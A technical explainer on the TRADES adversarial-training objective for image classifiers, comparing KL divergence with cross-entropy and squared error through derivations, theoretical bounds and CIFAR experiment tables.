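In the running example, where p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and q = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), replacing KL divergence with cross-entropy reverses the direction of the update to the clean logit of the true class. With β = 6, the gradient of the whole loss with respect to that logit is +1.17 with KL divergence and −0.69 with cross-entropy, so gradient descent lowers the clean confidence with KL divergence and raises it with cross-entropy.

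If the arguments are swapped, which the paper allows, even the attacks no longer agree, because the entropy term is then that of the perturbed prediction, which changes as the attack proceeds. Cross-entropy in this order is largest when the perturbed prediction puts all its probability on the class to which the clean prediction assigns the lowest probability, while KL divergence also subtracts the entropy of the perturbed prediction.

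Virtual adversarial training offers a partial precedent for the entropy term. In 2017 experiments with few labels, Miyato and colleagues added the entropy of the clean prediction to the KL penalty, which makes the total equal in value to cross-entropy. On a larger network, this cut the CIFAR-10 test error from 14.18% to 13.15%. They measured clean accuracy, so the result is only weak evidence about robustness.

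The next table compares the three penalties for two classes. The two-class regulariser uses the logistic loss with λ = 1, and the other two columns are in nats.

| Probability of first class, clean → perturbed | Scores | Two-class regulariser | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.999 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.73 → 0.73 | 1, 1 | 0.452 | 0.582 | 0 |
| 0.95 → 0.95 | 3, 3 | 0.0002 | 0.191 | 0 |
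| 0.95 → 0.73 | 3, 1 | 0.070 | 0.361 | 0.170 |
| 0.51 → 0.49 | 0.04, −0.04 | 1.001 | 0.694 | 0.0008 |

In the first three rows the predictions are equal, so KL divergence is zero. But the regulariser from the theorem falls from almost 1 to almost 0 across these rows as the score moves away from the boundary, so minimising it encourages a confident margin. Only the last row contains a flip, and there the regulariser is above 1, as step 4 of the proof requires. KL divergence in that row is 0.0008, about 200 times smaller than for the harmless drop in the row above.

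KL divergence therefore cannot replace the regulariser in the proof. A larger β does not help, because two predictions on opposite sides of the decision boundary can be arbitrarily close, which makes the divergence between them arbitrarily small.

Cross-entropy does satisfy step 4, up to a constant. If the clean prediction favours the first class and the perturbed one does not, the cross-entropy is lowest when the perturbed prediction is (0.5, 0.5), where it equals log 2, or 0.693. Every flip therefore has a cross-entropy of at least 0.693, and the same minimum applies with more than two classes. Boundary error is then at most the average worst-case cross-entropy divided by 0.693. This bound can be very loose. The clean prediction in the running example has an entropy of 0.802, so that image counts as more than one error even before any attack. Still, the bound connects the cross-entropy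 version written in the paper to the theorem, a connection the KL version lacks.

### What a small KL divergence guarantees

KL divergence does give some protection against a flip, by Pinsker's inequality. In nats, it states that

KL(p‖q) ≥ ½ ( Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ| )²

Let m be the gap between the two highest clean probabilities. For another class to overtake the leading class, the leading class's loss in probability and the other class's gain must add up to at least m. The absolute differences between p and q then sum to at least m, so KL(p‖q) is at least m²/2. The predicted label therefore cannot change if KL(p‖q) is below m²/2.

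In the running example the gap is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so the label is safe below 0.125. The perturbed prediction is at 0.208 and has flipped. The exact threshold for this image is 0.147, reached when the first two classes tie at 0.45 each, so Pinsker's inequality is only slightly pessimistic here. (The later method SCORE also uses this inequality, in an argument for squared error.)

The protection depends heavily on the gap between the top two class probabilities. A clean prediction of (0.51, 0.49) is safe from a label change only when the KL divergence is below 0.0002, a threshold 625 times smaller than the previous one. Moving from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) changes the predicted class at a divergence of 0.0008. A low consistency loss is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the clean predictions are also confident.

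The clean term of the TRADES loss supplies some of that confidence, and together the two terms do bound robust error. If the true class has a clean probability of at least 0.75, the gap is at least 0.5, and a flip needs a divergence of at least 0.125. An image can therefore count as an error only if its clean cross-entropy exceeds 0.288, which is −log 0.75, or its worst-case divergence reaches 0.125. Averaging over images gives

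robust error ≤ (average clean cross-entropy) / 0.288 + (average worst-case KL) / 0.125

The formula holds for any number of classes and any data distribution, but it is informative only when both averages are small. With averages like 0.357 and 0.208 from the running example, the right-hand side is far above 1. The formula also requires the true worst-case divergence, and PGD may find a smaller one, so it cannot certify a trained network.

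### Which losses are consistent for adversarial error?

Theorem 3.1 uses the definition of calibration from ordinary classification, which has no attacker. Later work examines the harder question of whether minimising a surrogate under attack also minimises error under attack. A surrogate is *adversarially consistent* if every sequence of classifiers that drives the surrogate loss to its minimum also does so for the adversarial error. Calibration is the same requirement applied to one input at a time. For continuous losses of this kind, the two properties are equivalent in ordinary classification over all possible classifiers, but not under attack.

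The first results were negative. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, showed that no convex loss is calibrated for adversarial error when the classifier is linear. Convex losses include the hinge loss and the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. This is because when both labels are about equally likely, a convex loss favours scores near zero, which an attacker can flip most easily. In a small simulation, the best linear classifier under a hinge loss left 10.4% of points within the attacker's reach, compared with 1.2% under a non-convex ramp loss.

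In the original version of that paper, Bao and colleagues also said that calibration guarantees consistency. They withdrew the statement in a corrected version after Awasthi, Frank and colleagues found a counterexample in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021). Awasthi and colleagues also extended the negative result to some neural networks with one hidden layer, and concluded that the losses in common use have no guarantee.

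Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, removed the restriction to particular kinds of classifier and still found that no convex loss can be calibrated or consistent. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, then settled which losses are. Under mild assumptions, φ is adversarially consistent for every data distribution exactly when some score α satisfies

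½ φ(α) + ½ φ(−α) < φ(0)

In words, when the two labels are equally likely, a score that favours one of them must give a lower expected loss than a score of zero. For a convex loss, that expected loss is never smaller than φ(0), so every convex loss fails. A sigmoid shifted to one side passes, as does a ramp capped at 1.

Their counterexample is simple enough to try on TRADES. Both labels are equally likely at every point in a ball, and the attacker can move any point to any other. The best classifier gives every point the same label and has an adversarial error of ½. A classifier that scores the centre at 1/n and every other point at −1/n has an adversarial error of 1 for every n, because the attacker can always reach either sign. Yet as n grows, all the scores approach zero, and a convex surrogate loss approaches its minimum.

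These theorems cover losses of the form max φ(Y f(x′)), which is the form of PGD-AT. They do not cover the two-term TRADES sum, but a direct calculation on the same example is easy:

- **KL version.** The clean cross-entropy approaches log 2, the lowest value possible when labels are equally likely, and the divergence approaches 0. The total approaches its minimum while the adversarial error stays at 1, so this version is not adversarially consistent, whatever the value of β.
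- **Cross-entropy version.** Scores near zero also have the highest possible entropy. For any β above 1, giving every point the same non-zero score lowers the loss, so the bad sequence no longer approaches the minimum.
- **Two-class regulariser.** With the logistic loss and λ = 1, scores near zero cost 2.00 in total, while a score of 1 everywhere costs 1.63. The bad sequence again misses the minimum.

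The test ties the KL version's failure to the missing penalty for staying close to the boundary, but passing one test does not show that the last two versions are consistent in general.

How much this matters depends on the data. In their corrected paper, Bao and colleagues show that convex losses can be calibrated if the probability of each label is always at least a fixed distance from ½. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* gives an exact form of a related condition.

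That 2024 paper shows that, for data with a probability density, convex losses are consistent exactly when the classifier with the lowest possible adversarial error is unique, apart from regions where the label makes no difference to that error. In the counterexample, the best classifier is not unique, because "always positive" and "always negative" are equally good and most mixtures of the two are worse.

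*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) describes such failures as rather atypical and adds rates of convergence. For adversarially consistent losses, the excess adversarial error is at most a constant times the excess surrogate loss. Convex losses also have a bound, but it depends on the data distribution. It is not yet known whether these bounds are the best possible.

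The KL version of TRADES can similarly avoid the problem when every label is certain and inputs from different classes always lie more than 2ε apart, so that no attack can make them coincide. A sufficiently flexible classifier can then bring both the clean cross-entropy and the worst-case divergence arbitrarily close to zero, and the bound from Pinsker's inequality implies that the robust error also goes to zero. The problem remains only for data with ambiguous labels or overlapping classes, and for networks that cannot get near that minimum. CIFAR-10 models are among these networks, and their robust error remains substantial.

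For regression, where the output is a number instead of a class, the TRADES objective has firmer support. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, use squared error for both terms, with equal weights. They show that, after subtracting the unavoidable noise, the adversarial risk is at most twice the TRADES objective and at least a fifth of it, so making one small makes the other small. Their proof uses the inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² to split the error on a perturbed input into the error on the clean input and the change in the prediction between the two inputs. KL divergence satisfies no inequality of this kind, whatever the constants.

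## How does the KL term change the clean and the perturbed predictions?

The KL term in TRADES pulls the clean and perturbed predictions towards each other. Moving the perturbed prediction makes the network more robust, but moving the clean one tends to lower clean accuracy. The strength of each pull depends on the order of the arguments and on whether the code lets gradients flow through the clean prediction. Work from 2024 onwards splits the KL gradient into two simpler losses, and TRADES variants that adjust these losses separately do better on CIFAR-100.

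### Deriving the two gradients

Let z be the logits behind the clean prediction p, and w the logits behind the perturbed prediction q. The divergence splits into two sums:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ − Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

Only the second sum contains w. Softmax gives log qᵢ = wᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(wⱼ), so the derivative of log qᵢ with respect to wₖ is 1 − qₖ when i = k and −qₖ otherwise. Weighting these derivatives by pᵢ, adding them up and changing the sign gives

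∂KL/∂wₖ = qₖ − pₖ

Both sums contain p, so both depend on z. The chain rule needs two derivatives:

- ∂KL/∂pᵢ = log(pᵢ/qᵢ) + 1
- ∂pᵢ/∂zₖ = pₖ(1 − pₖ) when i = k, and −pᵢpₖ otherwise

Multiplying them and summing over i gives

∂KL/∂zₖ = pₖ · ( log(pₖ/qₖ) − KL(p‖q) )

The +1 drops out because the probabilities always sum to one. KL(p‖q) is the average of log(pᵢ/qᵢ) with weights pᵢ, so the bracket is the difference between one class's log-ratio and that average. If the attack has cut a class's probability by more than the average, the gradient is positive and gradient descent lowers that class's clean logit.

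In the running example, with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and q = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), these formulas give the gradients used earlier: (−0.30, 0.30, 0) on the perturbed logits and (0.246, −0.225, −0.021) on the clean ones. If gradient descent could change the logits directly, one step of size 1 would change the perturbed prediction to (0.53, 0.37, 0.10), which is correct again, and the clean prediction to (0.61, 0.28, 0.11). The clean prediction is still correct here, but an image on which the true class leads only narrowly could become misclassified.

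The clean cross-entropy has a gradient of −0.30 with respect to the true class's clean logit, so it pushes that logit up, against the KL term. The two gradients cancel at β = 0.30/0.246, or about 1.2. Above that value the KL term is stronger, which is why the combined loss lowered the clean confidence at β = 6 in the earlier calculation. Lowering the clean confidence is one way the KL term can reduce clean accuracy.

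### When the KL term takes effect

The clean cross-entropy dominates the TRADES gradient in the first epochs, so the network learns to fit clean images first. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* shows how much this order can matter, using an extreme test that replaces every CIFAR-10 training label with a random class. A network can fit such labels only by memorising each image.

TRADES with β = 6 reached nearly 100% training accuracy on both clean and attacked images. PGD-AT did not converge, although it fits the true labels as well as TRADES does. Changing the architecture, the optimiser, the number of attack steps or the perturbation budget did not make it converge. In the TRADES run, clean accuracy began to rise within the first 25 epochs while robust accuracy stayed flat. The KL gradient later became larger than the cross-entropy gradient, and the network then fitted the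 attacked images too.

The paper attributes the failure of PGD-AT to unstable gradients. A small change in the weights can move the worst-case image elsewhere within the perturbation limit ε, which changes the gradient abruptly. The paper's theorem bounds the difference between the PGD-AT gradients at two sets of weights by the difference between the corresponding clean gradients, plus 2εK, where K measures how fast the gradient changes with the input. The 2εK term stays the same however close the two sets of weights are. In the paper's measurements, the PGD-AT gradient changed abruptly near the starting weights, while the TRADES gradient changed more smoothly.

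In a follow-up experiment, training started with clean cross-entropy and shifted gradually to the PGD-AT loss, and it converged on random labels without any KL term. The advantage of TRADES in this test therefore seems to come mainly from its clean term, which lets the model learn the clean images first. Another consistency term might work equally well.

### Forward, reverse and symmetrised KL

Swapping the arguments swaps the two gradient formulas. Reverse KL, KL(q‖p), has the simple gradient p − q on the clean logits and the more complicated gradient on the perturbed logits. When the predictions are close, the choice of direction hardly matters, because the two gradients are almost equal and opposite for either KL direction.

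The choice matters when the predictions are far apart. The table gives the gradient on the true class's logit for the running example and for a more extreme case, in which the clean prediction is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the attack changes it to (0.01, 0.98, 0.01).

| Consistency term | Running example, clean | Running example, perturbed | Extreme case, clean | Extreme case, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
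| Forward KL | 0.246 | −0.300 | 0.135 | −0.970 |
| Reverse KL | 0.300 | −0.318 | 0.970 | −0.090 |
| Mean of the two | 0.273 | −0.309 | 0.552 | −0.530 |
| Forward KL, clean prediction detached | 0 | −0.300 | 0 | −0.970 |

In the extreme case, forward KL mainly corrects the perturbed prediction, which is the wrong one. Reverse KL barely moves the perturbed prediction and pushes the correct clean prediction hard towards the wrong class. Symmetrised KL, the mean or sum of both directions, splits the correction about equally between the two predictions. These gradients are a reason to prefer forward KL whenever the network is right on the clean image and wrong on the perturbed one, as is usual in a successful attack.

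The direction of the KL term also affects which perturbed images the attack finds. Forward KL grows without limit as the perturbed probability of any class approaches zero. Reverse KL cannot exceed the negative logarithm of the smallest clean probability, which is 2.30 in the running example. It reaches that value only when the perturbed prediction assigns all probability to the class with the smallest clean probability.

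Papers differ on which direction of the KL divergence defines TRADES. Teymourian and colleagues use the forward form, as does *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), while *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (2022) uses the reverse form. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) lists the perturbed prediction first inside a generic KL loss. This may still mean forward KL, since PyTorch's KL function takes the approximation first and the target second. Anyone reimplementing TRADES from a formula should therefore check it against the code.

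There is little direct evidence on the direction of the KL term. *Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) replaced the KL term in TRADES with symmetric KL and two other measures, varied β for each, and tested the networks with AutoAttack. Symmetric KL gave the best balance of clean and robust accuracy for the paper's own method, Squeeze Training. But Squeeze Training beat the original TRADES whichever of the three measures it used, so its results are weak evidence about the best divergence for TRADES. The paper tried β from 4 to 16 for TRADES with symmetric KL and from 2 to 10 with ordinary KL. Comparing two divergences at the same β would be misleading, because the same β can give different strengths of regularisation.

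Researchers have compared the directions more directly in language-model distillation, where a small model learns to match the predictions of a larger one. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), reverse KL raised average accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 34.31% to 42.65% in one setting, but it also made the small model's outputs sharper and less diverse. This result may not carry over to TRADES. The larger model stays fixed during distillation, so reverse KL cannot pull a good target towards a bad prediction, which is what happens in the extreme case above.

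### Stopping the gradient through the clean prediction

Detaching the clean prediction during the weight update is a simple way to protect it, because the KL term then moves only the perturbed logits. Forward KL and cross-entropy also become interchangeable.

In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) used this one-sided loss to train on unlabelled images. They describe their objective as very similar to that of TRADES, but they compute the clean prediction with a fixed copy of the weights. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 32,000 unlabelled ones, their method's robust accuracy was 12.9 points higher than that of baselines that used only the labelled images. The extra images explain much of that gain, so the experiment shows that the one-sided loss can train a robust network, but not that it is better than the two-sided loss.

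Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) tested the choice more directly in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* by splitting the consistency term into two parts. The first moves the perturbed output towards the clean one, and the second moves the clean output towards the perturbed one. They hypothesised that the second part corrupts the clean output and so conflicts with classification. Two losses conflict on a parameter when their gradients pull it in opposite directions.

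They first measured this with a penalty on the network's internal features. When the penalty moved both the clean and the perturbed features, over 40% of the parameters had conflicting gradients. The conflict was strong when they trained with only the part that moves the clean features, and it eased when they trained with only the part that moves the perturbed features. In TRADES, they also found that the gradients of the classification and KL terms pointed in opposing directions in many layers.

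Removing the conflict by stopping the gradient did not by itself improve accuracy. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy from 82.93% to 82.47% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.50% to 45.21%. Waseda and colleagues trace this to batch normalisation, whose stored averages are computed from both clean and perturbed images. When they gave each kind of image its own normalisation layers during training, stopping the gradient raised clean accuracy from 84.35% to 85.51% and AutoAttack accuracy from 47.96% to 49.30%.

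They then built an asymmetric version of TRADES with both changes and trained it on the same architecture and dataset.

| Loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 81.25% | 48.54% |
| Asymmetric TRADES | 85.62% | 48.58% |
| Asymmetric TRADES without the stopped gradient | 82.13% | 48.97% |
| Asymmetric TRADES without separate normalisation | 80.90% | 49.93% |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the gradient is stopped. Stopping it raises clean accuracy by 3.49 points and lowers robust accuracy by 0.39 points. This fits the gradient calculation, since the KL term's pull on the clean prediction does reduce clean accuracy. The benefit depends on separate normalisation, because without it (last row) the asymmetric version has slightly lower clean accuracy than TRADES.

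The comparison with TRADES itself is less controlled because the asymmetric loss also includes a cross-entropy term on the perturbed image and reverses the direction of the KL term. Reverse KL alone would do little to correct a confidently wrong perturbed prediction, but the added cross-entropy corrects it strongly (see the table of gradients).

Separate normalisation also changes the target. In the full version of the method, which compares internal features, switching only the normalisation layers to the clean-image ones at test time raised clean accuracy from 87.93% to 92.84% and cut accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.13% to 1.98%. The fixed target therefore comes from what is in effect an ordinary, non-robust classifier, and some of the improvement may come from the better target rather than the missing gradient.

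### KL as squared error plus cross-entropy

In 2024, Cui, Tian and colleagues, in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, proved that a sum of two familiar losses has the same gradients as KL divergence. Writing sg(·) for a quantity that the code treats as a constant, their decoupled loss is

¼ Σⱼ Σₖ sg(pⱼpₖ) · ( (zⱼ − zₖ) − sg(wⱼ − wₖ) )² − Σⱼ sg(pⱼ) log qⱼ

The first part is a weighted squared error between the logit gap for each pair of classes on the clean image and the same gap on the perturbed image. The second part is cross-entropy with the clean prediction as a soft label, a target that spreads its probability over several classes.

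Because of the constants, each part moves only one prediction. The squared error moves the clean logits, and the cross-entropy moves the perturbed ones with gradient q − p. Here is the first part for the running example:

| Pair of classes | Weight pⱼpₖ | Clean gap | Perturbed gap | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.14 | 1.253 | −0.223 | 0.207 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.07 | 1.946 | 1.386 | 0.039 |
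| 2 and 3 | 0.02 | 0.693 | 1.609 | −0.018 |

The first class is in the first two pairs, so its gradient is 0.207 + 0.039 = 0.246, the value found earlier. The gradients for the other two classes, computed the same way, are −0.225 and −0.021.

This also confirms the factor of ¼, because the double sum counts every pair twice, once in each order, and differentiating a square gives another factor of 2. If the sum counted each pair once, the factor would be ½.

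The decoupled loss and the KL divergence have the same gradients but different values. In the running example, the decoupled loss is 0.172 + 1.010 = 1.182, while the KL divergence is 0.208. This difference does not affect training by gradient descent, which depends only on the gradients.

If the code stops the gradient through the clean prediction, the entire squared-error part of the split disappears from the update and only the cross-entropy remains.

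### Improved KL

Cui and colleagues changed the squared-error part in two ways and called the result Improved KL. The first change lets its gradient flow through the perturbed logits as well as the clean ones. In the running example, this strengthens the gradient on the perturbed true-class logit from −0.300 to −0.546 and leaves the gradient on the clean prediction unchanged. Stopping the gradient is a different remedy because it removes a gradient term from the clean side.

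The second change computes the weights pⱼpₖ from the network's average prediction for a class instead of its prediction for the individual image. For an image of a cat, the average is taken over all training images labelled "cat". This helps most when the network is wrong about the individual image. Suppose the clean prediction is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) but the true class is class 1. The image's own prediction gives a weight of 0.08 to each pair that includes class 2, and 0.01 to the pair of classes 1 and 3. If the class average is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the two pairs that include the true class get the largest weights, 0.14 and 0.07.

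The ablation used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Its baseline was a strengthened version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights during training and gradually increases the perturbation budget.

| Consistency loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Decoupled KL (same gradients) | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| Decoupled KL with gradients through both predictions | 62.69% | 30.42% |
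| Improved KL, which adds class-averaged weights | 65.76% | 31.91% |

The first two rows have identical gradients, so the differences of 0.33 and 0.09 points between them roughly indicate the noise between runs. The first change alone gains 0.15 and 0.22 points over the second row, which is not clearly more than noise. Nearly all the improvement appears when the new weights are added.

Improved KL's gain in robustness is better supported than its gain in clean accuracy. It was more robust than KL at all six budgets tested, from 2/255 to 12/255. Its lead was 0.71 points under 20-step PGD and 1.62 under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. Gradient masking would normally make the lead shrink under a stronger attack. However, the paper's tables on other attacks and budgets list Improved KL's clean accuracy as 63.40%, with the same 31.91% under AutoAttack. If the 63.40% is right, the clean gain over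 KL is 0.53 points rather than 2.89.

The Improved KL experiments also put more weight on the squared-error part than ordinary KL does. In ordinary KL with β = 5, the squared error would have a factor of 5/4 = 1.25. The best setting for Improved KL uses a factor of 5, four times as much, and the lowest value in the ablation is 3. Some of the gain may therefore come from a stronger squared-error part, regardless of how its terms are weighted.

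### Generalized KL and the role of labels

Later experiments do not support crediting the true labels with nearly all the gain, although the 2024 ablation seems to suggest this because class-averaged weights use those labels. *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) raises each weight to a power γ between 0 and 1, which makes the weights more even. For a clean prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the largest weight is 98 times the smallest. With γ = 0.4 the ratio falls to about six, and with γ = 0 all the weights are equal.

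Combining their results with a 2024 test of unsmoothed class averages separates the effect of the labels from the effect of smoothing. In every row below, gradients flow through both predictions.

| Source of the weights | Smoothing | Uses labels | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image's own prediction | None | No | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| Image's own prediction | γ = 0.4 | No | 64.15% | 31.70% |
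| Class average | None | Yes | 59.99% | 31.35% |
| Class average | γ = 0.4 | Yes | 65.76% | 31.91% |
| Equal weights | γ = 0 | No | 67.99% | 30.98% |

Robust accuracy rises by 1.49 points from the first row to the fourth. Smoothing without labels accounts for 1.28 of those points, and adding the labels accounts for the other 0.21. Adding the labels also raises clean accuracy by 1.61 points. Class averages without smoothing reduce clean accuracy by 2.70 points, so labels alone are not enough.

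Smoothing probably helps because the original weights greatly reduce much of the squared error. When the clean prediction is confident, every pair of classes has a small weight, and pairs of unlikely classes have almost none. Smoothed weights keep those pairs in the loss.

The power γ also affects the balance between clean and robust accuracy. With class averages, increasing γ from 0 to 0.4 raises robust accuracy by 0.93 points and lowers clean accuracy by 2.23 points. At γ = 0.5, both are lower than at 0.4. Equal weights (γ = 0) give the highest clean accuracy in the table and still beat ordinary KL by 0.69 points under AutoAttack. With equal weights, the squared-error part uses no labels or predicted probabilities, and is proportional to the squared error between the two sets of logits after subtracting each set's mean.

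The improvements are smaller when training includes many generated images. The next comparison uses an existing recipe for training a WRN-28-10 on images from a diffusion model and changes only the consistency loss.

| Dataset and generated images | Consistency loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 50 million | KL | 72.58% | 38.83% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 million | Improved KL | 73.85% | 39.18% |
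| CIFAR-100, 50 million | Generalized KL | 73.65% | 39.37% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 million | KL | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 million | Improved or Generalized KL | 92.16% | 67.75% |

On CIFAR-100, the gain in robust accuracy over KL is 1.62 points without generated images, but with them it falls to 0.35 for Improved KL and 0.54 for Generalized KL. On CIFAR-10, the gain is 0.44 points, and clean accuracy falls by 0.28 points. The generated images matter far more than the change of loss. On CIFAR-100, the KL network trained with them has 8.54 points higher robust accuracy than the KL baseline in the ablation, although the two also differ in architecture and training recipe.

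## Is squared error better than KL divergence?

In a five-run test on CIFAR-10, replacing KL divergence with squared error raised the clean accuracy of TRADES by about two points and barely changed its robust accuracy. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proposed this change in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, where they argue that the usual definition of robustness causes part of the conflict between robustness and accuracy. Their theory identifies a real flaw in that definition, but it gives little reason to prefer squared error to KL. With larger networks and generated training images, the advantage mostly disappears when both losses use comparable training recipes.

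### Why the true label distribution is not optimal

Every image x has a true label distribution, p_d(x), which gives the probability of each class. A sharp photograph of a ship has nearly all its probability on "ship", while a blurred photograph of an animal might be 60% cat and 40% dog. Ordinary cross-entropy training reaches its optimum when the network's prediction p_θ(x) equals p_d(x).

The usual robust error compares the true distribution at x with the prediction at the worst nearby point x′. With D for the measure of difference, it is

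R = E[ max over x′ of D( p_d(x), p_θ(x′) ) ]

This asks for the same prediction everywhere within the perturbation budget. The true distribution usually varies a little from point to point, so a network that reproduces it perfectly still has a positive robust error. Pang and colleagues therefore propose the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, which compares the two distributions at the same point:

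SCORE = E[ max over x′ of D( p_d(x′), p_θ(x′) ) ]

The attacker still picks the worst point, but a network that matches the true distribution everywhere has a SCORE of zero.

To illustrate the difference, suppose there are two classes and two equally common inputs, A and B, and the attacker can turn either input into the other. The true probability of the first class is 0.9 at A and 0.6 at B. One network predicts exactly these probabilities, and another predicts 0.75 at both inputs. The ℓ1 distance in the table is the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' class probabilities.

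| Network | R with KL | SCORE with KL | R with ℓ1 | SCORE with ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.269 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.75 at both points | 0.063 | 0.072 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The usual robust error is lower for the flat network than for the true distribution, while SCORE is lower for the true distribution. Under KL, the flat network minimises the usual robust error. Pang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a small network on 60,000 points from a one-dimensional problem. Minimising the usual robust error gave an over-smoothed curve, and minimising SCORE nearly recovered the true one.

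Both networks in the table choose the first class at both points, so they have the same robust accuracy. SCORE changes the ideal probabilities but keeps the correct labels. Pang and colleagues assume that the class with the highest true probability stays the same within the perturbation budget, so they can still test with AutoAttack.

### Bounding SCORE with the triangle inequality

SCORE is easy to compute in a toy problem with a known p_d, but an image dataset has only one label per image. Finding the worst x′ by gradient ascent also requires the gradient of log p_d with respect to the pixels. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate this gradient with score matching, a technique from generative modelling, but the estimates were too noisy to train a classifier.

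They bound SCORE instead. If D is a distance metric, the triangle inequality gives, for any x and x′,

D( p_d(x′), p_θ(x′) ) ≤ D( p_d(x′), p_d(x) ) + D( p_d(x), p_θ(x′) )

Taking the worst x′ in each term and averaging over images turns the last term into R. The middle term becomes a constant C, which measures how much the true distribution varies within the attacker's reach and does not depend on the network. Two similar steps give the lower bound, and together they form Theorem 1:

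|R − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ R + C

In the example with ℓ1, C is 0.6. The flat network has R = 0.3, so its SCORE must lie between 0.3 and 0.9. Its actual SCORE is exactly 0.3. The upper bound makes training possible because minimising R needs only the labels.

KL divergence violates the triangle inequality, so this proof does not cover it. Squared error violates the triangle inequality too, but it is the square of a distance, the ℓ2 distance. Theorem 2 covers any increasing convex function of a distance. Squaring does not change which x′ is worst, and the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. Hence, with SCORE and C measured in ℓ2 distance,

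|SCORE − C| ≤ √R_SE

where R_SE is the usual robust error with squared error as D.

Theorem 3 connects this to TRADES. The TRADES objective lies between R and (1 + 2β)R if the same distance measures both the clean term and the consistency term and β is at least 1. At β = 6 the upper factor is 13, so the bound is loose. For squared error, (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² replaces the triangle inequality and gives looser bounds of ½R and (1 + 4β)R, with an upper factor of 25 at β = 6.

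These results do not show that squared error is better than KL. Minimising the upper bound still means minimising the usual robust error, which was the quantity under criticism. In the two-point example, the flat prediction of 0.75 is optimal under both squared error and KL, so changing the loss does not remove the bias towards constant predictions. Pang and colleagues also use Pinsker's inequality to derive almost the same bound for KL, with SCORE and C measured in ℓ1 distance and √(2R_KL) on the right-hand side. The choice between the two losses therefore depends on how they behave in training.

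### Robust overfitting

The lower bound in Theorem 1 may explain robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls during training while it continues to rise on the training images. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) report in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* that the fall begins shortly after the learning rate drops. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 54.37% at the best epoch, the 91st, to 45.29% at the last, while clean accuracy fell by only 1.96 points. The usual remedy is early stopping, which uses the network saved at the epoch that performed best on a validation set.

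Lowering R lowers the smallest possible SCORE until R reaches C. Below C, further reductions force SCORE up because the network's predictions are now smoother than the true distribution. In a one-dimensional demonstration with the ℓ2 distance, C was about 0.12, and SCORE began to rise when R reached roughly that value. With KL as the training loss, SCORE began to rise when R reached the robust error of the true distribution itself.

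Extra images reduce robust overfitting, as Wang and colleagues showed by adding images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

| Generated images | Best AutoAttack accuracy | At the last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |

Training accuracy fell as the training set grew, so the training loss no longer came close to zero. This fits the SCORE explanation, since overfitting should not begin if R stays above C. But it fits equally well with the common explanation that 50,000 training images are too few for robust generalisation.

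The SCORE explanation is also incomplete. Over-smoothing would make the probabilities less accurate, but in robust overfitting the network gets fewer labels right. The flat network in the two-point example has poor probabilities and makes no additional mistakes, so over-smoothing alone does not account for a nine-point drop. Pang and colleagues say their explanation is not conclusive, and Wang and colleagues wrote a year later that the cause was still debated.

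### How the gradients differ

With p for the clean prediction and q for the perturbed one, the gradient of squared error on the perturbed logits is

∂SE/∂wₖ = 2qₖ · ( (qₖ − pₖ) − Σᵢ qᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ) )

KL's gradient is qₖ − pₖ. The extra factor qₖ in squared error's gradient matters most when the attack has pushed the true class's probability close to zero. The next table compares the gradients of squared error and forward KL with respect to the true class's logit, for the running example and for the earlier extreme case, in which the attack turns a confident correct prediction into a confident wrong one.

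| Consistency term | Running example, clean | Running example, perturbed | Extreme case, clean | Extreme case, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.246 | −0.300 | 0.135 | −0.970 |
| Squared error | 0.210 | −0.264 | 0.057 | −0.038 |

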